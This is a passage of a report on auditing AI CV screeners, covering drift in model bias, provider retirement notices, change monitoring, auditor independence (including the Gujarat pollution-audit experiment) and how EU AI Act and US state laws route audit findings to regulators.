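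The study measures each preference with Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the amounts vary). In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders. The standard deviation was about €36,000, so *d* was 0.47, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. If the amounts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen founder from an elite university would get more than a randomly chosen other founder about 63% of the time.

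| GPT-4.1's preference (*d*) | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite over other universities | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| French over White American names | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma over White American names | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Women over men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Chinese over US universities | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British over US universities | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

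The October round shows how much the results vary over a short time. The premium for elite education changed by 0.01 in five weeks, compared with 0.10 over the year. The preference for women changed about as much in five weeks as it had in a year, so the change over the year could easily be noise.

A joint test of nine preferences, including the six in the table, found that the overall pattern had changed (*p* = 0.005). If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would occur about once in 200 tests. Identifying which preferences changed is harder, because nine tests at the usual 5% level would have a 37% chance of at least one false alarm if they were independent. Facchini therefore used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest *p*-value by nine, the next by eight, and so on. Facchini also treated the 36 names as the units of evidence, because thousands of answers about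 six French names are weak evidence about French names in general.

No single change was statistically significant under this stricter test. The corrected *p*-value was 0.131 for French names and 0.585 for elite education. Both changes were significant when Facchini counted every answer separately, as many auditors would. The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4.1's answers changed, but weak evidence about any one preference.

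The comparison also cannot show whether the outputs changed because OpenAI served the same model differently or because it quietly replaced the model. Facchini's program did not record which model answered in 2025, so the comparison has to infer the model from the code that sent the requests.

### What the replacement models did

Facchini also compared each of the four original models with its successor from the same provider and found a different pattern of preferences in all four pairs. Only the OpenAI pair was tested on the same day. In the other three pairs, the tests were a year apart, so the differences could come from the delay as well as the change of model.

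| Provider | Elite premium, original | Elite premium, successor | *d*, original | *d*, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

An auditor could describe some of these changes as either an improvement or a deterioration. Mistral's premium fell in euros, but the effect size *d* more than doubled because the successor model's amounts varied much less. Only DeepSeek's change in the elite premium remained statistically significant after correction for all 36 comparisons.

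DeepSeek's bias also shifted from how much money founders received toward whether they were funded at all. The original funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, while the successor funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who were funded, the gap in the amount they received fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported a large improvement. She could make the same mistake with the CV screener by comparing the scores of shortlisted men and women without checking how many of each were shortlisted.

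Newer models may not be stable either. Over five weeks, the elite premium rose from *d* = 0.71 to 0.88 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and fell from 0.34 to 0.17 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Claude's change remained significant after the correction. Facchini repeated each run only once, so even that change might be ordinary variation between runs.

### Whether a bias outlasts the evidence for it

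Facchini argues that a bias can persist across a class of models even as the evidence about any one of them goes out of date. Companies train their models on similar data and in similar ways, so the models may share a bias, and replacing one with another does not remove it. But if an auditor measured only one model, her result no longer describes the product once the provider changes that model, even if the bias remains.

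The premium for elite education fits this argument well. It was positive in all 16 runs with the original pitch, across five providers. In October 2026, it passed the strict test in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch; all three exceptions were with GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini framed the theory after the first two rounds, so their results are only consistent with it. The October test is stronger evidence because Facchini had fixed the expected direction beforehand.

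The preference for French names fits less well, since it apparently vanished from GPT-4.1 within a year. An auditor who tested only that model in 2025 could not have known which of its preferences would last. Facchini suggests auditing whole classes of models, which would help to find the preferences they share. But the elite premium ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 with the original pitch alone, and an employer that has to compare an impact ratio with 0.8 needs to know the size of the bias as well as its direction. An auditor can use a class audit to decide what to look for in the next model, but still has to measure the size of any bias there.

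The models favoured women in this CV-screening task, so the study also does not show that a bias against women would persist. Facchini chose elite education because its effect was large enough to track, and does not claim that the premium for it is unfair.

### How much notice providers give

Facchini examined 43 passages from the public documents of five model providers and Together AI to find out when customers learn of a change. The notice these companies promised before retiring a generally available model ranged from none to six months.

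| Company | Promised notice | Example of actual notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | 61 days for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | not documented for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | none | about 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

OpenAI allows itself a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no reason given for GPT-4.1. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* warns that some cloud companies set their own retirement dates, so an integrator has to check the dates set by the company it rents from.

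None of the public contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same, though privately negotiated ones might. This finding is based on passages coded by a single researcher with help from a language model. The notice periods cover only the retirement of a model. Anthropic promises that its dated models stay fixed, but the promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. OpenAI warns that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that these changes can alter a model's output.

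Fine-tuning makes a model's retirement harder to manage. OpenAI retires fine-tuned versions together with the model they are based on. If the integrator had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its 200,000 old CVs, it would lose the fine-tuned model on 14 January 2027. It could not fine-tune a successor the same way, because OpenAI will stop accepting new jobs on its self-service fine-tuning platform on 6 January. The integrator would have to rebuild the screener by other means, and the old audit would provide little evidence about the new screener.

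### Six ways to keep a finding current

| Remedy | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed yearly audit | One full audit a year | Changes between audits |
| Re-audit after a change | An audit for each important change, and someone to follow announcements | Changes that nobody announces |
| Continuous monitoring | From cents a year for a simple alarm, plus staff time to investigate | The cause of a change, and effects on cases outside the test |
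| Version record in every response | Engineering work by the provider | Whether a change affected the bias |
| Stated conditions of validity | Little to write, more to check | Conditions that outsiders cannot observe |
| Own copy of an open-weight model | Computers, staff and delayed upgrades | Changes in applicants or in how recruiters use the scores |

A yearly audit, such as New York City requires, is simple to plan and enforce, but a model can change before the next audit. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 189 endpoints (the online addresses through which customers use models) every hour for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came at random and at that rate everywhere, an endpoint would have a 58% chance of at least one change in the year after an audit.

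The rate varied widely between providers, and Chauvin and colleagues found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This does not necessarily contradict Facchini's result for GPT-4.1, because the two studies overlap by only about three months and Chauvin and colleagues flagged only large shifts in the response to a single one-letter prompt.

#### Re-auditing after a change

Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the timing of audits to how fast things change, with a yearly or half-yearly review of a provider's governance, extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and automatic monitoring of the model's behaviour. An integrator can automate part of this because OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in machine-readable form.

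Facchini would also re-audit when the provider's configuration code changes. OpenAI has attached such a code, called `system_fingerprint`, to some responses, but re-auditing whenever it changed would mean far too many audits. Ristea and Mavroudis sent one fixed prompt repeatedly to six OpenAI model names over two months and collected 69,600 codes. The dated GPT-4.1 version that Facchini audited returned 163 different codes, and the most common appeared in only 8.4% of responses. Many of these codes may reflect harmless differences between servers. OpenAI is also phasing the code out, and its newer interface does not return it.

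Someone still has to decide which changes warrant a new audit, and Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus on this. For the CV screener, the parties could agree on a full audit whenever the provider replaces the model, and a short test after any other known change.

#### Monitoring between audits

Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap method for detecting changes to a model. It sends the letter "x" to the model, requests one token (a word or part of a word), and records the probabilities of several possible answers. A statistical test then checks whether their averages have shifted by more than chance would explain. In experiments with five small models, the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods. But only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers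 could reach through a large online marketplace for models returned the probabilities.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects changes using only the model's text. It sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the answers with earlier ones. In trials, it detected a new model, different software or a compressed version at the next check. A small change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, took 18 checks to detect.

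Both methods can show that a model has changed, but not whether it now treats women differently. To find that out, the integrator needs to run test CVs. Having the model read 500 pairs, at 1,500 tokens per CV, would cost $4.50 at the price Chauvin and colleagues assumed, $3 per million tokens. The integrator could afford this every month, but 12 independent tests at the 5% level would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. The integrator should use a stricter threshold or, as Leshin and colleagues do, add up the evidence from successive checks. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test requests and answer them with the old model.

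#### Version records and conditions of validity

If every response included a version record, the auditor could tell which results came from the model she had tested. The model's name is not enough, since Claude's results changed in five weeks while the name in its responses stayed the same. The record would have to cover the weights, filters, settings and software. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest running the model in a secure enclave that signs each answer together with a report of the exact configuration. The auditor could then see any change, but the provider would have to build and run this system at great expense. Even a perfect record would list many changes that don't affect applicants.

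Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to be downgraded automatically when those conditions no longer apply. The finding about the CV screener might read: "The women's impact ratio was 0.86 for warehouse applications from April to June, with version 7 of the instructions, a cut-off of 60 and the named model version. This finding expires after 12 months, or earlier if any of these conditions changes or the monthly test shows a significant fall in the ratio."

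The employer can check the cut-off and the type of job, and the integrator can check the instructions, but neither can be sure that the model is still the one that was audited. Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim "unbound" if later users cannot reliably identify the system it describes. Such a claim may have been true, but an employer cannot know whether it applies to the product they are using.

#### Running a copy of the model

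An integrator that runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own computers decides when to change the model. It can also keep the old version, so an auditor could retest it years later. Providers usually make such retesting impossible when they retire a closed model, and Anthropic acknowledges that researchers then lose access to the model for comparative studies.

An integrator that rents an open-weight model from another company does not have this control. Of the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found, 34 affected open-weight models. When Leshin and colleagues monitored one such model, Kimi K2, in November 2025, the version hosted by DeepInfra triggered an alarm at nearly every check, while the version hosted by Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none. Another host, Parasail, confirmed that an alarm in December followed its switch to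 a different hardware supplier after a machine failed.

The integrator would therefore have to keep its software and hardware fixed too, or retest the screener whenever it changed them. It would also need computers and specialist staff, and would have to choose between installing improvements and keeping the audited version. The employer would still depend on the integrator to report changes. Because the impact ratio also depends on the employer's jobs and applicants, the deployment audit is worth repeating every year even if the product doesn't change.

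### A schedule for the CV screener

Combining the cheaper remedies is probably the most realistic option for a small integrator that rents its model. The integrator could use a dated model version, check it daily for changes where the provider allows this, and run the test CVs every month. The employer could recalculate the impact ratio from real applications every quarter and commission a full audit once a year. The contract should require the integrator to pass on retirement notices and report failed tests to the employer within a few days.

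If the provider announces that it will retire the model, the next full audit should start early. If the audit takes six weeks, 60 days' notice leaves 18 days to fix problems, while two or three weeks' notice is too short to finish the audit. The integrator should run the same CVs through the old and new models while both are available. If the provider redirects requests to a new model without warning, the employer can have recruiters read every rejected CV until the integrator has tested the replacement.

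## Whether auditors paid by the audited company can be trusted

An employer that commissions a yearly audit of its CV screener can switch auditors whenever it dislikes the result, and so can the integrator and the model provider. An auditor who wants to keep her clients therefore has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks her to be.

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from auditing a model provider and hopes to keep the contract for three more years. A critical report would raise her chance of losing it by 30 percentage points, so criticism would cost her 0.3 × $600,000 = $180,000 on average. If being exposed as careless would cost her $5 million, she can expect to make more money by being lenient unless the chance of exposure is above 3.6%. Most reforms try to change one of these numbers. For example, assigning auditors to companies stops the client from dropping her,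 and checking her work makes exposure more likely.

Credit ratings provide some evidence that such incentives matter. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies themselves. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. The paper also cites psychologists who argue that an auditor deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial, so she may bias her report without noticing.

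### In defence of commissioned auditors

A company that commissions an audit can give the auditor documents, interviews and unreleased models that an outsider would lack. METR relied on such access to review Anthropic's risk reports and still criticised the company's evidence. However, a company that volunteers for a review may expect to do fairly well, so METR's criticism is weak evidence of how auditors would treat a company with more to hide. METR's position also shows that an auditor can depend on a company without taking a fee, because the company decides whether to invite the auditor back.

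Auditors also have reputations to protect, and clients or investors may sue them over a negligent report. Transparency Coalition gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed as a result. But that risk did not stop Andersen from approving the books. And Enron's failure was impossible to miss, whereas a CV screener could disadvantage women for years without anyone finding out that its auditor had been careless.

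The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes rules that Anthropic has proposed for outside reviews of developers. The evaluator would have no financial interest in the developer and would read the unredacted risk report. It could publish almost anything, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review, except confidential information. This would remove the veto that Anthropic had over publication of METR's review. The summary does not specify whether an ordinary fee would count as a financial interest.

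### The experiment in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit by a firm they choose and pay. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit that should have cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, which suggests that many auditors were skipping measurements.

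Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They chose 233 plants at random and made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
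4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at a sample of plants in both groups.

| Result | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants under the new system |
|---|---|---|
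| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings, across all pollutants, that auditors wrongly put within the limit | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the whole difference.

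The plants also polluted less, with emissions 0.21 standard deviations below those of the other plants about six months after the last audits. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, which shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the reduction came from the worst polluters. An honest report put these plants at the greatest risk of punishment, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases just above the limit.

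Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They could not separate the effects of the four changes, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. In 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors and checks on their work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator also adopted a predetermined fee.

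### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat method would suit audits that a second auditor can repeat. She could recalculate the CV screener's impact ratio from the same application records, and any large difference would need an explanation. The New York State Comptroller's staff did something similar when they re-examined published hiring audits and found problems the city had missed.

Paying an auditor a bonus for matching a second auditor's findings would work less well for judging whether a model conceals its aims. Two careful auditors could disagree, and there is no agreed test to settle which of them is right. The bonus might then reward the first auditor for guessing what the second would say. The provider may also have changed the model in the ten days between the two checks.

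Gujarat's rules also fixed which pollutants auditors measured, whereas a company that commissions an AI audit often decides which product, version and risks the auditor examines. Assigning auditors at random would achieve little if the company could still exclude its worst product from the audit.

Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and one could replace another fairly easily. An auditor of a model provider may need months to understand its systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year where learning about a client is expensive. Gujarat's plants also faced a regulator that punished serious violations, while an employer in New York City has had much less reason to worry about what an honest auditor would report.

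### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness | California's 2026 laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a third party | The client cannot reward leniency with another contract | Needs several qualified auditors | Not required |
| Pooled fees | The client does not control the auditor's pay | A fee set too low pays for poor work | Not required; the client may pay, but not according to the result |
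| Rotation | Limits how long one client can reward an auditor | Each new auditor has to start learning again | Not required |
| Cooling-off periods | Keep people from auditing their own recent work or a future employer | Exclude some of the most experienced people | 12 months before an audit, none afterwards |
| Disclosure of financial ties | Readers can judge the risk of bias | Leaves the incentive in place | Verification organisations report relevant changes in funding |
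| Inspection of auditors | Raises the chance of exposure | Inspectors need similar skills and access | Investigation after a complaint |

The remedies work better together. If clients still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when someone checks the work. An auditor assigned by a third party will probably skip some tests if the fee doesn't cover their cost. Rotation looks weak on its own, since Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting.

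Financial auditing relies mainly on inspecting auditors' work. After Enron, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set up a nonprofit body to decide who may audit public companies, inspect their work, investigate misconduct and set fines. Three former heads of the US financial regulator also wanted companies to rotate audit firms, but Congress did not require this. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the audited party hired the auditor directly in every audit market they knew of.

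### California's and Virginia's laws

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets up a public registry. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered AI audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law.

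A registered auditor must:

- have no interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair her independence, although reasonable pay for the audit does not count by itself;
- not audit anything that she materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client;
- not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit;
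- not let anyone on the audit seek or accept a job with the client while it is under way;
- report the audit's limits, including any gaps in access, and keep the supporting evidence for ten years.

An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but the legislature dropped that rule. Licensed accountants can satisfy the bill's independence rules by following their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. For other auditors, the Government Operations Agency may investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. The bill requires auditors to give their reports to the client, but not to the state or the public.

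The second law, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), creates a higher status for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating these "independent verification organizations". The auditors may accept "reasonable market rates" from the companies they assess, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. They must stay free of the company's control and report each year on their methods and on changes to relevant funding or governance. The agency must develop procedures for suspending or removing them, for example over conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

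The ban on payment by result addresses the most obvious form of the conflict of interest, but a company can still give its next contract to another auditor, which was the source of the $180,000 incentive above. Unlike the Illinois law, SB 813 does not require any company to hire an auditor.

Virginia has so far asked only for a study. HB 797, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), directed the commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether a framework for verification organisations would be feasible. The commission had to consider the risks of AI used in the state, how to measure them, existing standards, other states' practices and the cost. If it recommended a framework, it also had to consider licensing. The legislature set aside $25,000 for this work, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework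 for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). The Act concerns preventing personal injury and property damage, so it might not cover a biased CV screener. It also does not require the commission to consider who should choose or pay the auditor.

### Accreditation and ISO/IEC 42006

Management standards already have an international system for checking auditors. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. A certification body audits the organisation against that standard, and an accreditation body checks the certification body. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certification bodies, particularly on auditors' competence and how long an audit should take.

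This makes it harder for an ordinary quality auditor to start certifying AI companies after a short course. Accreditation bodies also watch some audits in person, which is a mild form of the checks in Gujarat. But the audited company still chooses and pays the certification body, which pays the accreditation body. An integrator's certificate covers how the company manages AI, so an employer should not take it as evidence that the CV screener treats women fairly.

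### Whether there are enough auditors

The supply of auditors differs by stage. Firms that calculate selection rates for employers existed before New York required bias audits, and accountants can check contracts, payslips and electricity bills. Fewer people can trace a dataset's origins or test how a parser and a language model work together. The shortage is probably worst at model providers, which are hiring people with the same skills an auditor needs.

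*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others, concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. One member of the report's writing group has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. A strict cooling-off rule would make auditors more independent but might discourage some experts from becoming auditors.

The number of auditors matters further down the chain too. Gujarat allowed each four-person team to audit at most 15 plants a year. At that rate, the 10,000 employers in the earlier example of shared audits would need about 670 teams. Fewer might be enough because software can do much of the calculation, but someone still has to interview recruiters and check the records. If lawmakers require audits before there are enough competent auditors, companies may buy the cheapest report, as many plants in Gujarat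 did.

### Protection for uninvited auditors

Uninvited auditors avoid this conflict of interest because the company neither chooses nor pays them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that journalism or public outcry has often prompted audits of AI. In 2020, for example, Twitter users noticed that the site's image-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, and Twitter later confirmed it.

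Such testing can break a website's terms of use, and US researchers long feared this might be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to create fictitious profiles on hiring websites to look for discrimination. A federal court in Washington, D.C. ruled that breaking the sites' terms would not by itself violate the Act. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but a test for bias may not count as security research. A company can still close a tester's account or sue for breach of contract.

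California's new laws do not give uninvited auditors a right of access or protection from such a lawsuit. AB 1405 protects employees who report misconduct by their audit firm, but it doesn't mention outsiders who test a product. A researcher who only sends test CVs to an employer probably does not have to register, since she is not assessing internal controls. It is less clear whether she has to register if she uses leaked internal documents to judge whether the company complies with state law.

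## How audit findings reach regulators, courts and affected people

If a competent and independent auditor finds that the CV screener selects women at 0.73 times the rate of men, her report does not by itself oblige anyone to act. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes accountability as a relation between an agent and a forum, a body that can demand information from the agent, discuss it and impose a sanction. One of Kun's examples is the Magna Carta of 1215, under which 25 elected barons could hold the king of England to his promises. Any four of them could bring him a complaint, and if he did not remedy it, the barons could use force.

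An audit mainly supplies the information. It can also help the forum reach a judgement if the auditor compared the ratio with an agreed limit. But the auditor cannot fine the integrator or order the employer to reread the rejected CVs. Kun argues that there is no accountability without a sanction, and that sanctions are meant to improve future behaviour, which here would mean repairing the screener.

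*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, by Hopkins and colleagues, distinguishes four responses to harm: recourse stops it, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening. For a woman whom the screener wrongly rejected, recourse might mean that a recruiter takes over her application, repair might mean an interview, and reparation might mean money for the lost chance. A regulator that only orders the integrator to correct the parser protects later applicants but does not help her.

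### Which AI Act duties apply in December 2026

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as a high-risk use of AI, so the authorities that enforce the Act should become an important forum for the CV screener. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

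| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | Relevance to hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 for most | An interview product may not infer candidates' emotions from their faces or voices |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | The integrator must receive information about the model |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | The Commission can investigate and fine the model provider |
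| Duties for high-risk uses, including recruitment | 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 | The integrator must test and document the screener, and the employer must monitor it |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, originally 2 August 2027 | None for an ordinary CV screener |

Many screeners will stay outside the high-risk rules even after December 2027. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption extends to later copies of the same type and model. An integrator that sells its first copy in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same product to new employers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but systems for private employers have no final deadline.

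The amendment does not specify whether replacing the language model inside a screener counts as a significant change in design. It probably should count, since successor models behaved differently from the originals in Facchini's tests. The integrator would save money by arguing that it doesn't, and an auditor's record of the model versions would be useful evidence in that dispute.

### When another company takes on the provider's duties

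The integrator normally has the provider's duties for the CV screener. Under Article 25, another company takes on these duties if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk, as an employer would by telling a general office chatbot to rank applicants.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in its original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. An employer would not become the provider by moving the cut-off score within the range the integrator tested, but it probably would by fine-tuning the screener on its own past hires.

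The 2026 amendment then requires the original provider to give the new one enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide targeted technical access for testing. Authorities will be able to fine a company that breaks these rules, or the rule that the integrator and its suppliers must agree in writing on information and access. However, the original provider doesn't have to help the new one if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The chatbot's seller could therefore avoid the duty with one sentence in its terms of use. All of these rules start in December 2027 for recruitment.

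A separate test applies to general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a company that modifies a model as a model provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. If the original training covered 15 trillion tokens and the integrator fine-tunes the model on 200,000 CVs of 1,500 tokens each, the fine-tuning covers 300 million tokens, or 0.002% of the original amount. Computing power grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so the fine-tuning would fall far below the threshold. The integrator would be responsible for the screener, and the original provider would remain responsible for the model.

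### Following one finding of bias

The finding of 0.73 could reach someone with the power to act on it in several ways.

| Route | Who receives the finding | Who must act | If nobody acts | Usable for the CV screener in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment before sale | Integrator | Integrator | A faulty product goes on sale | No |
| Supervision under the AI Act | National authority, sometimes the AI Office | The authority, then the company it orders to make changes | The product stays in use | Barely, as the main duties do not yet apply |
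| Data protection impact assessment | Employer | Employer | The data protection authority can intervene if it finds out | Yes |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment | Certain deployers, then the national authority | The deployer | The authority can impose a penalty | No |
| Serious incident report | National authority | Integrator | The authority can impose a penalty | No |
| Contract | Integrator | Whoever the contract names | The employer can sue or leave | Yes, if it negotiated suitable terms |
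| Discrimination claim | Court | The applicant has to sue | She gets nothing | Yes |
| Request for an explanation | Applicant | Employer | She can complain or sue | Partly |

#### Conformity assessment

A conformity assessment checks whether a product meets the Act's requirements before anyone sells it. Among the systems the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric ones currently require an outside assessor. An outsider's finding about the CV screener will therefore reach the integrator only if the integrator commissioned an audit or a customer passed one on.

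*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* criticises the Act because a regulator can check that a company tested its system and completed the documents without judging whether the testing or the documents made the system safer. An integrator could record the 0.73 in a complete file and still sell the product. An auditor can make this harder by stating plainly which requirement the product fails.

#### Supervision

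A national authority will supervise the screener because the integrator and the model provider are separate companies. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises a system instead when one corporate group develops both the model and the system, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. It would supervise a CV screener that the model provider itself sold, or one that LinkedIn built into its platform. Employers that use such products usually remain under national supervision.

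A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to step in. The Office must answer within four months. It can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and appoint independent auditors. It can also make a company's commitments legally binding, impose fines, and add daily penalty payments of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. It must publish its decisions on commitments and breaches.

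Equality bodies, which enforce non-discrimination law, gain a way to obtain evidence by asking the national authority for documents that companies created under the Act. If necessary, the authority must request these from the integrator or employer. An equality body could use an auditor's finding to decide which documents to ask for, though the most useful ones may not exist before December 2027.

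#### Impact assessments

The Act will require a fundamental-rights impact assessment only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. A city hospital that screens nurses' CVs will have to do the assessment and notify the authority of the results, but a warehouse company that screens applicants' CVs will not.

Both employers may already need a data protection impact assessment, which EU law requires when processing is likely to create a high risk for people. If the warehouse company's assessment predicted that the screener would treat men and women alike, the company should revise it after the finding of 0.73 and add safeguards, such as having a recruiter reread the rejected CVs. If a high risk remains, the company has to consult the data protection authority, which can order it to stop the processing. But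 employers do not routinely send these assessments to the authority, so a regulator may never learn that the company ignored the audit. The hospital may reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment in its fundamental-rights assessment.

The 2026 amendment also lets employers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or disability, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One condition is that no other party may receive or access the data. Read strictly, this would bar outside auditors from seeing the data, so they might have to give the employer a test program to run and then check the results.

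#### Incident reports

Breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights count as serious incidents under the Act. The provider of a high-risk system normally has 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it. An impact ratio of 0.73 may not establish a breach, because the employer might justify the gap. The integrator could therefore decide that it has nothing to report, particularly if its own tests gave a better result. It would help to agree on a reporting threshold beforehand, so that the integrator does not make this decision after seeing a bad result.

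#### Purchasing and contracts

Contract terms can require action before the high-risk rules apply. The employer and the integrator could agree that if the quarterly ratio falls below 0.8 and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, the integrator must investigate within five working days and report the cause within 30. If the integrator misses a deadline, the employer could stop paying and end the contract. Applicants are not parties to the contract, so they usually could not enforce these terms.

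*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives a UK example of how a regulator can strengthen a buyer's position. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires financial firms to ensure that suppliers of outsourced services disclose important changes, cooperate with the regulator, and give auditors access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms. According to the paper, suppliers will probably resist making similar promises about AI agents, whose actions are harder to predict.

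The same paper points out that one finding can lead to action under several laws. Bias that a bank discovers through monitoring for the FCA may also reveal breaches of data protection law and the AI Act. Regulators no longer have to argue that the bank should have known about the bias, because the monitoring report shows that it knew. This makes the finding more useful to regulators, but it also gives companies a reason to avoid looking for bias, or to ask their lawyers to keep the audit confidential.

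### What the Commission can do to a model provider

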